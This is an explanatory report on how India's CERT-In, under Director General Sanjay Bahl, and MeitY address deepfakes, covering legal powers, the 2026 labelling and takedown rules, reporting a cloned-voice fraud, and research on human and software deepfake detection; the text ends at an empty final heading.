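# Sanjay Bahl and CERT-In on deepfakes, synthetic media fraud and detection

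## Who deals with deepfakes in India, and where CERT-In and Sanjay Bahl fit

The Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In) is India's national agency for responding to cyber incidents, and Sanjay Bahl is its Director General. CERT-In has published detailed guidance on deepfakes, which are video, audio or images made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. Bahl's reported remarks seldom mention deepfakes. Most of his relevant remarks concern AI-enabled deception in general, and some are about ordinary security habits. NeGD's *Digital India* (2026), a press release from the government's National e-Governance Division about a January question session with Bahl, is headlined with his view that cybersecurity "must become a daily habit".

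Other officials' statements about AI and fraud are easy to misattribute to Bahl. In July 2026 Jitin Prasada, the minister of state for electronics and information technology, told the lower house of parliament that AI could produce "highly convincing multilingual" social engineering, meaning attacks that work by tricking people. *India's Cybersecurity Measures Against AI Threats* (2026), a report by the news agency ANI, covers that statement and Prasada's account of CERT-In's exercises and detection systems.

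### Deepfakes, cloned voices and the harm they do

Deepfakes are a type of synthetic media, which means any content generated or altered by AI, whether harmful or not. Voice cloning software uses recordings of a person to read typed text aloud in that person's voice. For example, someone can use a chief executive's conference talk or television interview to generate a request for an urgent payment in the executive's voice.

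The options for responding to a deepfake in India depend a good deal on the harm. Impersonation fraud takes money or access from people who believe the fake. *The Rising Tide Of Deepfakes In India* (Goel, 2026) describes one of the earliest Indian court responses to this kind of fraud. AI-generated videos had shown Ankur Warikoo, an entrepreneur and influencer, endorsing WhatsApp groups and fraudulent stock tips. In May 2025, the Delhi High Court barred the unknown people behind the videos from circulating them further and ordered platforms to remove them.

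Misuse of a person's likeness harms that person even if no money is paid. In September 2023, the actor Anil Kapoor won an order against unauthorised commercial use of his name, image and voice, including AI impersonation. Around the same time, a manipulated clip of the actress Rashmika Mandanna led to a criminal investigation. Political or wartime misinformation affects the wider public. A fabricated clip of a general admitting defeat can do damage without any payment, and perhaps without an individual victim who would file a complaint.

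A single video can do several of these things. The Warikoo fakes used his face to target other people's savings. In another 2025 case that Goel describes, fake videos of the cardiologist Naresh Trehan promoted supposed cures, which also endangered patients. Fraud is closest to CERT-In's work because the agency's legal mandate covers cyber security, not reputation or truth in politics.

### What CERT-In can order and what it can only advise

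CERT-In has operated since 2004. In October 2009 the central government appointed it the national agency for incident response under section 70B of the Information Technology Act, 2000. It works under the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY). The section, which the legal reference site Lawgist reproduces in *Indian Computer Emergency Response Team to serve as national agency*, gives CERT-In a long list of advisory and coordinating functions and, in a short provision, a strong power to give orders.

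Under sub-section 4 of section 70B, CERT-In collects and analyses information on cyber incidents, forecasts them and sends out alerts, takes emergency measures and coordinates the response. It also issues guidelines, advisories, vulnerability notes and white papers. These publications are advice, and section 70B sets no penalty for ignoring them. They make up most of what CERT-In puts out and include the deepfake advisory of November 2024. PIB's *CERT-In* (2026), a backgrounder from the government's Press Information Bureau, reports 1,530 alerts, 390 vulnerability notes and 65 advisories for 2025, when the agency handled more than 2.94 million incidents. It gives no separate figure for deepfakes.

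Sub-section 6 lets CERT-In, in carrying out its functions, demand information from and give directions to service providers, intermediaries (the Indian legal term for services that carry or host other people's content), data centres, companies and "any other person". Anyone who fails to comply risks up to a year in prison, a fine or both. Parliament raised the maximum fine from one lakh rupees (100,000) to one crore (10 million) with effect from 30 November 2023, as MeitY's *Gazette Notifications regarding date of appointment* (2023) sets out, and left the prison term unchanged. Older explanations of the law, including CERT-In's own, still give the smaller figure.

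The recipient of an order commits this offence by disregarding it. Section 70B does not make creating a deepfake an offence, and a court can take up a case under the section only if an officer authorised by CERT-In complains. India has no separate deepfake statute, as Goel points out, so prosecutors use the Information Technology Act's provisions on impersonation and identity theft, and the general criminal code, against fraudsters.

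CERT-In issued its broadest orders on 28 April 2022, in *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022). The directions require companies, intermediaries, data centres and government bodies to synchronise their computer clocks, keep system logs for a rolling 180 days, name a contact person for CERT-In and report certain incidents within six hours. They remain the basic reporting rule, and CERT-In's *Advisories* page still linked to them in 2026.

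### Sanjay Bahl

Bahl previously worked in corporate security, as global chief security officer of Tata Consultancy Services, a large Indian IT services company, and as chief security officer of Microsoft's Indian business, according to a biography from the National Institute of Securities Markets (NISM). He has a second government post as Controller of Certifying Authorities, according to Lokmat Times' *CERT-In building robust and trusted cyber defence architecture* (2025). The Controller licenses the bodies that issue digital signature certificates.

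The Data Security Council of India's newsletter for January to March 2026 lists Bahl as Director General (DSCI, 2026). No news of a successor had appeared by early December 2026, so he very probably still holds the post, though no announcement from that month confirms it.

### Platforms, incidents and crimes

Three parts of the government deal with deepfakes. MeitY regulates platforms. It sent them advisories on deepfakes in 2023 and 2024, and its binding rules on AI-generated content took effect in February 2026. The Information Technology Act also lets the government order intermediaries to block content, and requires them to take down unlawful material once officially notified.

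CERT-In handles the technical side of an attack by working out which systems were affected, how to contain it and who else to warn. MeitY's *Awareness About Cyber Threats* (2024), the ministry's answer to a parliamentary question that mentioned deepfake scams, describes how CERT-In works with service providers, regulators and the police to disable phishing websites and help investigate fraud. A specialist team under its guidance handles incidents in the financial sector. CERT-In also runs the National Cyber Coordination Centre, which scans internet metadata for threats. Metadata can expose a malicious domain, but it probably couldn't show that a voice on a phone call is cloned.

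State police forces investigate deepfake crimes, alongside the Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre (I4C), which the Home Ministry set up to deal with all types of cybercrime. An I4C handbook of scam alerts has separate entries for "Deepfake Cybercrime" and social media impersonation, as well as older frauds such as SIM swapping.

These responsibilities overlap somewhat. Goel notes that I4C also issues orders to remove content, and a government portal called SAHYOG automatically sends removal notices to intermediaries. So an order to take down a deepfake may come from the part of government that handles crime as well as from the ministry that writes the platform rules. According to Goel, CERT-In usually contributes technical alerts on deepfakes.

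### Reporting a cloned-voice fraud

Suppose an accountant at an Indian company takes a call from what sounds like the managing director and, as instructed, transfers four million rupees to an unfamiliar account. An hour later, the accountant learns that the real managing director knows nothing about it. The company now has up to three reports to make, and none replaces the others.

The company should first alert its bank and report the fraud on 1930, the toll-free national helpline, or at cybercrime.gov.in, the Home Ministry's reporting portal. Speed matters most at this step because the fraudster can move the money through other accounts. The portal takes complaints about all types of cybercrime, and the helpline helps people file them in their own language.

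An ordinary phone call leaves nothing on a platform to take down. But if the fraudster also set up a fake profile of the managing director, or posted a cloned message where other employees or customers could find it, the company can complain to the grievance officer whom the platform must appoint. According to Goel, the 2026 amendment cut the time platforms have to resolve a grievance from 15 days to seven, with much shorter limits for some kinds of content. If the platform does nothing, the company can appeal to a Grievance Appellate Committee.

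The report to CERT-In is about the incident, and the company has to work out whether the 2022 directions apply. An annexure to the directions lists 20 types of incident that organisations must report, and neither deepfakes nor voice cloning is among them. The closest entry is number vii, "Identity Theft, spoofing and phishing attacks". CERT-In's *FAQs on Cyber Security Directions* (2022), which explain each entry, define spoofing as a person or program that "successfully masquerades as another by falsifying data" and so gains an illegitimate advantage. A cloned voice fits that description well, but the call is a weaker match for phishing, which CERT-In defines as an attempt to steal sensitive data, because this caller wanted a payment.

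Entry xiv, on incidents "affecting Digital Payment systems", probably does not cover the example, because the fraudster deceived the accountant and the payment system worked as designed. CERT-In's explanation of the entry does mention financial fraud, but mainly as a result of attacks on banks' IT, cash machine networks and the SWIFT messaging system. The last entry, xx, probably does not apply either, since it concerns attacks on systems "related to Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" and the fraudster used AI as a tool. Other entries would apply if the fraud went further. If the caller had first broken into the managing director's email to learn about pending invoices, that would be unauthorised access (iii), and stolen customer records would make it a data breach (xi).

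Even entry vii may not cover a con carried out entirely by telephone. The FAQs define a cyber security incident as an event that breaches a security policy and results in, among other things, unauthorised access, disruption or unauthorised changes to data, and such a con may involve none of these. But the directions also cover "cyber incidents", a term defined in the Act and the 2013 rules rather than in the directions, so a company that relied on the narrower term "cyber security incident" would be taking a risk.

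Then there is the deadline. On the wording of the directions, an organisation must report any listed incident within six hours of noticing it or of hearing about it from someone else. The FAQs narrow this considerably. There CERT-In applies the six-hour limit to listed incidents that also meet certain criteria:

- severe attacks on public information infrastructure
- data breaches or leaks
- large-scale or very frequent incidents, such as intrusions into computers and websites
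- incidents that affect people's safety

A single payment obtained with a cloned voice does not appear to meet any of these conditions. The case would qualify if a customer file had also been stolen, and it might if many companies were receiving such calls.

Even for incidents outside those criteria, the FAQs relax only the deadline and still describe reporting the listed types as mandatory, "as early as possible". The FAQs are also weak authority, because CERT-In says in them that they are not a legal document and do not alter the Act or the rules made under it. Lawyers writing for Conventus Law warned that officials might not apply the relaxations uniformly. CERT-In also says it will use the penalties reasonably and when non-compliance is deliberate, but that assurance is in the same non-binding FAQs.

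The safe course for the company is to treat the call as spoofing and report it within six hours. Reporting takes little effort, because CERT-In accepts reports by email, fax and phone (1800-11-4949) and lets an organisation send what it knows at the time and add the rest later. A confidentiality clause in a contract does not excuse the company from reporting. The company also cannot pass the duty to a contractor. If an outside accounting firm took the call, whichever of the two notices the incident must report it. CERT-In then analyses the report, coordinates with others involved and may ask for more information, including the system logs the company must keep.

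Private individuals do not have to report incidents to CERT-In, because the 2022 directions do not cover individual citizens. A parent who sends money after a call in a child's cloned voice, for example, should ring the bank and 1930.

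## Rules for platforms, from the advisories of 2023 to the binding labels of 2026

In early November 2023, a video spread on Indian social media that appeared to show the film actress Rashmika Mandanna stepping into a lift. Someone had put her face on footage of Zara Patel, a British-Indian social media personality. The clip was not a fraud, but within days it had made deepfakes a national political issue. Prime Minister Narendra Modi voiced concern that month, and the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced plans for regulations specifically for deepfakes, according to JURIST's *India government issues advisory to combat deepfakes on social media platforms* (2023).

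MeitY relied on advisories until draft labelling rules appeared in October 2025. Advisories are letters setting out what the ministry expects of platforms under the Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021, or IT Rules. It announced one on 7 November 2023, according to Fox Mandal's *MeitY Asks Social Media Intermediaries to Identify Deepfakes*.

That advisory went to "significant social media intermediaries", the IT Rules' term for platforms with more than five million registered users in India. MeitY asked them to make reasonable efforts to identify misinformation and deepfakes, and to remove them within 36 hours of a report. The official release, published in Indian Bureaucracy as *Centre issues advisory to social media intermediaries to identify misinformation & deepfakes*, cites Rule 7 of the IT Rules, under which a platform that fails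 to act can lose its legal protection. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the minister of state for IT, also urged victims to go to the police.

Chandrasekhar said the 36 hours ran from a report by either a user or a government authority. Three months later, MeitY gave parliament separate deadlines in *Issue of Deepfakes in India* (2024). Platforms had 36 hours after a court order or government notice, 72 hours after most user complaints about prohibited content, and 24 hours if the complaint came from the person shown in a morphed or sexual image. Mandanna could therefore have demanded removal within a day even before the ministry sent any advisory.

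### Rule 3(1)(b) and safe harbour

Section 79 of the Information Technology Act protects intermediaries from liability for what their users post. This protection, known as safe harbour, depends on conditions that include the due-diligence duties in the IT Rules.

Rule 3(1)(b) sets one of those duties. It lists 11 types of prohibited content, which platforms must tell users about and make reasonable efforts to stop them from posting (Vikaspedia, *MeitY issues advisory to all intermediaries to comply with existing IT rules*, 2023). Clause (v) covers misinformation and clause (vi) covers impersonation. Neither clause mentioned AI, but MeitY considered deepfakes to be misinformation made with AI, so it held that the rule already applied.

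A platform that neglects these duties loses safe harbour, but a prosecutor or complainant still has to show that it broke some other law. The ministry's answer to parliament mentions the offence of forgery intended to harm someone's reputation. Even so, having to defend each post on its merits would be a serious threat to a company that carries millions of them a day.

An advisory restating Rule 3(1)(b) changes little in law, because the rule binds platforms whether or not the ministry writes to them, although a letter makes it harder for them to plead ignorance. Advisories are not binding rules in Indian law, as IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* points out, so the ministry needs other legal authority if it uses one to add a duty.

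The advisory of 26 December 2023 mostly restated existing rules. MeitY told all intermediaries to align their terms of use with Rule 3(1)(b), remove misinformation and impersonation (including deepfakes), and make it easy for users to report violations. They also had to warn users that breaking the rule could lead to prosecution. The ministry set no new removal deadline and again warned that intermediaries could lose safe harbour if they did not comply.

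But some of the requests went further than the rules. MeitY wanted platforms to remind users of the prohibited content at every login, for example, whereas even the binding rules of 2026 require a reminder only once every three months. It also asked for extra measures against adverts for illegal loan and betting apps. JURIST reported that the ministry did not share the full text, so outsiders could not easily check how far the additions went.

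At this stage, MeitY said it would monitor compliance over the following weeks and then amend the rules or the law, according to Business Standard. Yet Chambers' *Investing in AI in India* reports that when members of parliament asked about deepfakes, the ministry maintained that existing law was adequate.

### The demand for permission in March 2024

MeitY's advisory of 1 March 2024, *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms* (2024), was much more ambitious. It followed a controversy over the answer Google's Gemini chatbot gave to a journalist who asked whether Modi was a fascist. MeitY restated Rule 3(1)(b) by telling all intermediaries and platforms not to let users share unlawful content through AI models. It also told them to prevent bias, discrimination and threats to the electoral process.

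The ministry then added that anyone offering "under-testing / unreliable" AI models to Indian users needed the government's explicit permission and had to label the output as possibly unreliable. It wanted immediate compliance and a status report within 15 days.

Rule 3(1)(b) concerns what users post, not whether a company may release a model, so the permission requirement was a new duty. In the penalty clause, MeitY threatened prosecution for breaches of the Act or the IT Rules but did not claim that ignoring the advisory was itself an offence. It is therefore hard to see which rule a company would have broken by releasing an untested model without permission. *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024), by the Indian law firm JSA, objected more generally that the legal basis and enforceability of these advisories were unclear.

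The government replied that only big technology platforms would need permission, according to a headline in LatestLY's *Govt Removes Permit Requirement for Untested AI Models*. That reply may have reassured start-ups, but it did not address the question of legal authority and contradicted the advisory's text.

On 15 March MeitY replaced the advisory with a new one that dropped both the permission requirement and the status report. The reports had been due the next day, according to SCC Online. AZB & Partners' *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024) describes the change as presumably a response to industry concerns. Nachiappan's *India's Nimble AI Approach* (2024) treats the reversal more favourably, as evidence that the government could adapt quickly. But the government could move quickly because an advisory skips the procedure for making rules,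 which is also why the original demand had weak legal support.

MeitY sent the replacement advisory to eight significant social media intermediaries "for now", according to Business Today's *New advisory of MeitY* (2024). The advisory still relied on the due-diligence duties, and intermediaries were still expected to comply immediately or risk prosecution under the Act and other criminal laws. It replaced the permission requirement for unreliable models with a labelling requirement. Saraf and Partners' *Advisory on AI usage by platforms and intermediaries* notes that it also broadened the description of unlawful content to include material illegal under any law, not just the IT Rules.

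In March 2026 the ministry proposed giving its advisories legal force. Draft Rule 3(4), in MeitY's *Inviting feedback comments of stakeholders* (2026), would make compliance with the ministry's advisories, clarifications and guidelines part of due diligence under section 79. A platform that ignored an advisory like that of 1 March 2024 could then lose safe harbour. The courts might have to decide whether the ministry can create duties by letter.

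### From suggested labels to a binding rule

The labelling idea outlasted the permission requirement. On 1 March 2024, MeitY advised intermediaries whose software could produce deepfakes to label the output or embed permanent metadata in it. The metadata could identify the software, its user or the "first originator" of a deepfake. The 15 March version emphasised identifying content as synthetic more. According to LatestLY, the metadata had to identify a user only if that user had altered the content.

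The draft amendment of October 2025 proposed making the suggestion a legal duty, with a visible label covering at least 10 per cent of an image. MeitY invited comments, and WITNESS (2025), a human rights organisation that helps people use video as evidence of abuses, was among the respondents. Khaitan & Co's *MeitY notifies the IT Amendment Rules 2026* describes how the ministry then narrowed its definition of synthetic content. The ministry also replaced the 10 per cent requirement with a duty to label "prominently".

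MeitY notified the final amendment on 10 February 2026, and it took effect on 20 February. It regulates "synthetically generated information", and content has to meet three conditions to count:

- It is audio, visual or audio-visual, so text alone is outside the definition.
- Someone has used a computer to create or alter it artificially or algorithmically, and it appears real.
- It depicts a person or event in a way that people are likely to find indistinguishable from a real one.

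Vikaspedia's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules* gives voice cloning as an example of what the definition covers. The definition does not require intent to deceive or harm caused. A realistic AI-generated video made for an honest advertisement can therefore qualify, while an obvious cartoon of a politician probably does not.

MeitY's *IT Act & Rules*, the government's question-and-answer document on the amendment, lists exemptions for routine edits such as cropping, compression and brightness correction, and for blurred faces, subtitles, translations and educational material with hypothetical examples. The exemptions do not cover edits that produce a false electronic record, as LawStreet Journal points out, so retouching a scanned certificate is exempt unless it changes the name on it.

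Intermediaries must use reasonable technical measures to block some synthetic content. The banned categories include deceptive impersonation and forged documents, which matter most for fraud, as well as sexual abuse material, intimate images made without consent, fabricated events such as riots, and material that helps people make weapons or explosives.

Other synthetically generated information can stay up if it carries a prominent label and permanent metadata or another record of provenance (where the content came from and how it was changed). Intermediaries may not offer a button that removes the watermark or exports the file without its metadata. CERT-In also recommends watermarking to organisations, but its recommendation is not binding.

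Significant social media intermediaries have further duties under Rule 4(1A). Before a post appears, the platform has to ask the user whether it is synthetic, check the answer by technical means and label the post if it turns out to be synthetic. A platform that knowingly permits or promotes content that breaches the rules, or knowingly fails to act on it, is deemed to have failed in due diligence. It may then lose safe harbour, as it could under the advisories, but the labelling duties are now in the rules themselves.

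### Faster removal and the objections to it

The amendment also shortened the time that platforms have to respond:

| What starts the clock | Old limit | Limit since 20 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Court order, or reasoned notice from an authorised official | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| Complaint about nudity, sexual content, impersonation or morphed images | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Other requests to remove content under Rule 3(1)(b) | 72 hours | 36 hours |
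| General complaints | 15 days | 7 days |

A platform that receives a government notice at 11 am must comply by 2 pm. LexisNexis' *What has government laid down on AI labelling?* explains that these limits apply to all content, not only AI-generated posts. The three-hour limit therefore covers an authentic video that an official considers unlawful, including under laws on public order and national security, as DW noted.

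Much of the free-speech criticism concerns this combination of speed and breadth. Singh (2026), in *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*, describes the fear that platforms with no time for human review will turn to automated removal and take down parody, satire and political commentary. The amendment arguably adds to the incentive to remove content, because platforms keep safe harbour when they take content down under the rules, including with automated tools, but might lose it if they leave up something unlawful. A realistic satirical clip of a minister is especially at risk, because the platform has to decide within hours whether it is deceptive impersonation or permissible content that needs a label.

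Officials reply that 36 hours was too long once content had gone viral. This argument is persuasive for intimate images and investment scams, which can do most of their damage on the first day, but less so for disputed political speech. A wrong removal can also do its damage on the first day, and the user has little chance to object beforehand. One safeguard is that a notice must give reasons and come from an officer of at least the rank of deputy inspector general.

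The consultation is also in dispute. The ministry had taken comments on its October draft, but in March the technology policy publication MediaNama (2026) filed an information request asking whether the ministry had consulted anyone about the three-hour limit.

Platforms may also struggle to comply. Cyril Amarchand Mangaldas' *Summary Note* (2026) calls the ten days between notification and enforcement an "aggressive timeline". Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* questions the burden of detecting synthetic content and whether platforms can manage two-hour removals. Smaller companies would find the cost of moderation and detection tools hardest to bear. MeitY addresses these concerns mostly through the wording of the rules, which require "reasonable and appropriate" technical measures, not perfect detection. That gives platforms some leeway, but how much will be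 unclear until a court or the ministry judges a particular failure.

### Challenges in court

The rules were still in force in August 2026, when the government summarised them in an official statement reported in IANS's *India Tightens Deepfake Rules* (2026). MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026), published on 26 February, had corrected only references to criminal statutes.

The main court cases began before the February amendment and concern the government's power to order removals. Section 79(3)(b) of the Act withdraws safe harbour from an intermediary that does not remove unlawful content after official notice, and Rule 3(1)(d) sets out the procedure. Critics argue that the section only describes when a platform loses protection and gives officials no power to order takedowns. The comedian Kunal Kamra and the lawyer Haresh Jagtiani challenged the system on free-speech grounds in petitions filed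 on 4 February. They objected that officials could block content without proper safeguards, according to Mahajani (2026) in *Kunal Kamra And Senior Advocate Haresh Jagtiani Move Bombay HC*. Singh (2026) found in *'Bid to eliminate the messenger'* that users whose posts were removed got little explanation and had little legal recourse.

X, formerly Twitter, appealed after the Karnataka High Court rejected a similar challenge it had brought. The central government then asked the Supreme Court to take over that appeal and the Bombay petitions. It argued that the high courts had disagreed, because the Bombay court had struck down an earlier amendment to Rule 3(1)(b)(v) that let a government fact-check unit identify false information about the government. The rulings conflict less than this suggests because, as The Tech Trace's *SC stays challenges to Section 79(3)(b) content takedown regime*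 points out, the Bombay ruling was about what users may not post and the Karnataka ruling was about how platforms must remove it.

On 22 July 2026 the Supreme Court paused the high court challenges while it considered the transfer, but it did not suspend the takedown rules. In September the Bombay High Court adjourned its two petitions indefinitely, Benwal (2026) reported in *Bombay High Court Adjourns Sine Die Petition Filed By Kunal Kamra*.

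In August, X asked the Gujarat High Court to modify an order from a public-interest case on deepfakes that required it to join SAHYOG, the government's portal for removal notices, according to LiveLaw's *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction* (2026). On 19 November, the Delhi High Court agreed to hear the government and Meta respond to a petition by LiveLaw, a legal news publisher. LiveLaw wants two Instagram reels about Supreme Court proceedings restored and is contesting mandatory automated blocking, according to its own report on the case (2026). No judgment on the validity of the February amendment had been reported by early December 2026.

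### A fake advert and a cloned voice

The rules work best against deepfakes posted on a platform. Suppose a fraudster uploads an advert in which a deepfake of a famous investor recommends a trading group. The fraudster must declare the video as synthetic or lie about it, and a large platform must check the declaration. The advert would be unlawful even with a label, because the rules ban deceptive impersonation outright. If the advert still gets through, the investor can complain and the platform has two hours to remove it. Removal means fewer people will see the advert, but it won't recover anyone's savings, and the fraudster may return under another account.

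The rules do much less about a private call like the one to the accountant in the earlier example. The definition of synthetically generated information includes cloned voices, and telecom operators are intermediaries under Indian law, as Freshfields notes. But nobody uploads a phone call, so no platform asks for a declaration or adds a label.

The rules might still apply to the company that supplied the voice-cloning tool, since intermediaries must try to prevent deceptive impersonation. A fraudster can avoid them by running freely available software on a private computer. Even if the tool embeds metadata in the audio file, the accountant won't receive that metadata, because a phone line carries only the sound.

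## CERT-In's advice on spotting deepfakes, and how well detection works

The accountant in the earlier example has to judge the managing director's voice without any label or metadata. CERT-In writes advisories for people in this position. Its advisories have covered AI since at least May 2023, when it published one on threats from AI-based applications, according to MeitY.

In December 2023, CERT-In warned the public about fake kidnapping and ransom calls. Fazal (2024) describes the method in *MeitY's CERT-In trials anti-deepfake tech to combat AI-driven scams*. Scammers collect videos, photos and personal details from social media and use them to imitate the face or voice of a victim's relative or friend. They then claim an emergency and demand money at once, often in gift cards or cryptocurrency.

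### The advisory of November 2024

CERT-In's fullest advice is its advisory of 27 November 2024 on deepfake threats and countermeasures. The available details come from a law firm's summary, Khaitan & Co's *Growing Concern over Deepfakes* (2024), so the advisory may contain more, such as a list of visible flaws in deepfakes. The threats in the summary include disinformation and financial fraud in which scammers pose as company executives or family members.

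The advice covers three ways of catching a deepfake:

| Approach | Advice to individuals | Advice to organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for flaws in the media | None in the summary | Invest in AI detection tools and keep them updated; give security teams forensic tools and training |
| Checking through a second channel | Verify the source before acting or sharing; compare the content with reliable sources | Call back before sensitive transactions; use multi-factor authentication for digital communications |
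| Provenance | None in the summary | Watermark official media; trace the origin of media with provenance tools or a reverse image search |

CERT-In's remaining measures make an attack harder or limit the damage. It advises individuals to share fewer high-resolution photos and videos, tighten their privacy settings and protect their accounts with multi-factor authentication. It advises organisations to watch social media for fakes that target them, hold sensitive discussions on encrypted channels, carry out security audits, and prepare a crisis plan and legal remedies.

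A month later Rajasthan's state government issued its own deepfake advisory for individuals and organisations, according to IANS's *Rajasthan govt issues advisory on protection from Deepfakes*. Consumer guides tend to focus more on flaws in the fakes. Moneylife's *Fraud Alert*, for example, tells readers to look for odd blinking, poor lip-sync, inconsistent lighting and robotic voices, though it also recommends checking the source.

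In a separate warning, whose date is uncertain, CERT-In described criminals who appear on video calls as police officers, using morphed or fake images. According to Free Press Journal, the victim accepts a friend request from a stranger, then gets a video call from a supposed officer who threatens to implicate them in a crime unless they pay. CERT-In advises people to refuse such requests and calls, keep screenshots as evidence, report the crime and seek help from trusted family and friends. Talking to someone else is a simple second-channel check and may be the most useful part of the advice, because the scam depends on a frightened person deciding alone.

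It isn't always clear how much such a fraud relies on deepfakes. S. P. Oswal, chairman of the Vardhman Group, lost seven crore rupees (70 million) to scammers posing as government officials. Fazal mentions fake documents and virtual settings. Jaju and Pitale (2026) write in *From Deception to Accountability* that scammers in what is apparently the same case staged a fake Supreme Court hearing entirely with deepfakes. Either way, a call to the real court or police would expose the fraud.

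### The call in Sunil Mittal's voice

Sunil Bharti Mittal chairs Bharti Enterprises, the group behind the mobile operator Airtel. In October 2024 he told a conference that a senior finance executive in Dubai had received a call imitating Mittal's voice and tone and ordering a money transfer. The executive recognised the call as fake, and Mittal later listened to a recording and found it "perfectly done", according to NDTV's *When Sunil Bharti Mittal's Voice Was Faked By AI*. OECD's *AI Voice Cloning Scam Targets Bharti Executive* (2024) classes the call as a near miss because no money was transferred.

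Listening for flaws would probably have failed here, since the imitation stunned even Mittal. Provenance tools would have had nothing to examine in a phone call. Watermarks on Bharti's official videos would not have stopped anyone from copying Mittal's voice from them. Mittal also could not easily limit the recordings available to a fraudster, because speaking in public is part of his job.

The callback procedure would have stopped the fraud. The executive would have hung up, called Mittal or his office on a number the company already had, and learned that he had given no such order. Calling back on a number the caller supplied would only reach the fraudster again. Requiring a second person to approve large payments would also have helped, though this isn't in the summary of CERT-In's advice.

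The executive's knowledge of the boss saved the company. Deccan Herald's *When scammers cloned billionaire Sunil Mittal's voice to con his executive* reports that the executive realised Mittal wouldn't ask for such a large transfer. A better-informed fraudster could have made a request that seemed in character, such as a routine payment to a known supplier with "new" bank details, and only a callback or similar check would have caught that.

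Callbacks can also fail because the real person may not answer. A fake kidnapper can claim to have taken the child's phone, and a fake chairman can say he is about to board a flight. A company can refuse to pay until someone has confirmed the order, provided that junior staff know they won't be punished for keeping the chairman waiting. A parent will find that rule much harder to follow, and may do better to call the child's school or friends.

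### How well people recognise deepfakes

Listening for flaws may still be useful even if one clone is convincing. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), the largest study of human listeners, is based on an online game in which 1,768 people made 35,532 judgments of English audio clips. The fakes came from 138 speech systems. Players could replay each clip, and they learned the answer after every round.

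They recognised 71.2 per cent of the fakes but only 64.1 per cent of the real recordings. In a similar game in 2021, both figures were about 73 per cent. So people had become only slightly worse at catching fakes but much more suspicious of genuine speech. They did worst on fakes from commercial voice services, which are widely accessible to fraudsters, catching 61.3 per cent.

An employee on a phone call hears the voice once and isn't expecting a test, but may know the boss's voice well, which the game did not measure. The high rate of false suspicion is another reason for callbacks, because staff who relied on their ears could delay many genuine instructions as well as miss fakes.

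Results for video vary more. In *Fooling the Mind Twice*, Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) showed 110 people 40 clips from each of two research collections, half of them fake. Participants judged 63.3 per cent of clips correctly in one collection and 59.5 per cent in the other, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. After learning the right answer for each clip, they judged the same clips again and reached only about 68 per cent. Their confidence was about 12 points higher than their accuracy.

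*Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) reports higher scores, 79 per cent on real videos and 72 per cent on deepfakes. Participants were equally confident about both, so their confidence did not indicate whether they had spotted a fake. *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026) has the most favourable result, with people beating automated detectors on short videos. When they called a video fake, they were right about 99 per cent of the time, but they missed 29 per cent of the fakes. This suggests that an obvious flaw in a video is a good reason to refuse a request, but that people miss too many fakes to trust a video just because they see no flaws.

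Training can help people spot deepfakes, at least in still images. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) taught people to recognise visible flaws in fake faces from five image generators. Accuracy among the 524 participants rose in most conditions, and the 342 who took a follow-up test five months later showed no significant decline. Images from newer generators were not always harder to spot.

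However, the gains were generally larger when the training covered the specific generator, and someone who receives a fake rarely knows which one made it. Flaws differ a lot between generators. Guo and colleagues found malformed teeth in images from three older generators but none in their samples from Stable Diffusion 3.5 or GPT-5. Checking the teeth would falsely reassure people about those images.

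### How detectors perform on real deepfakes

Software usually beats people in controlled tests. Müller and Choong's detector was right 94.5 per cent of the time in the game where human players averaged 68.7 per cent. But deepfakes that circulate online come from many tools, and they change as platforms compress them and users edit them.

For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from 2024. Users of social media and of TrueMedia.org, a free detection service, had flagged the material as possibly manipulated. The main measure was AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real item. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

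Open-source detectors did far worse on the newer data than on the older datasets their developers had used. Their AUC fell by 50 per cent for video, 48 per cent for audio and 45 per cent for images. One audio detector, AASIST, dropped from 1.00 to 0.43. The best commercial products were more useful, with accuracy of 78 per cent on video, 89 per cent on audio and 82 per cent on images. The audio figure may be too high, because when the team could not trace a clip's source, they labelled it fake only if it had audible signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors agreed.

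Some of the weaknesses are especially relevant to India. Even after retraining on part of the new material, audio detectors were about 7 per cent less accurate on languages other than English. Background music reduced accuracy by about 18 per cent, and a fraudster can easily add music to a fake advert.

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos from real political incidents, mostly American. The best commercial tool classified about 93.5 per cent of the images correctly. On video, all three commercial tools were less accurate than simply labelling every video fake, which would have scored 81.5 per cent because most of the videos were fake. Labelling everything fake would be useless in practice, but the comparison shows how much an accuracy figure depends on the mix of real and fake material.

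CERT-In's advice to keep detection tools updated is well supported. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a detection company's paper, reports that nine of 11 downloadable detectors scored between 48 and 63 per cent on a test of current audio fakes, and attributes the failures of free tools to old training data. The company has an interest in making free tools look bad, but *Deepfake-Eval-2024* offers similar evidence.

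Miyachi and Uys (2026), in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, also tested their own company's product, BitMind. The November 2025 version of its video detector had an AUC of 0.864 on clips from recent generators. The April 2026 version, trained on material from those generators, reached 0.936. But the April version caught only 24 per cent of the fake videos in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* when set to flag at most 1 per cent of real ones. For images the figure was 58 per cent.

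### Why most alerts could be false

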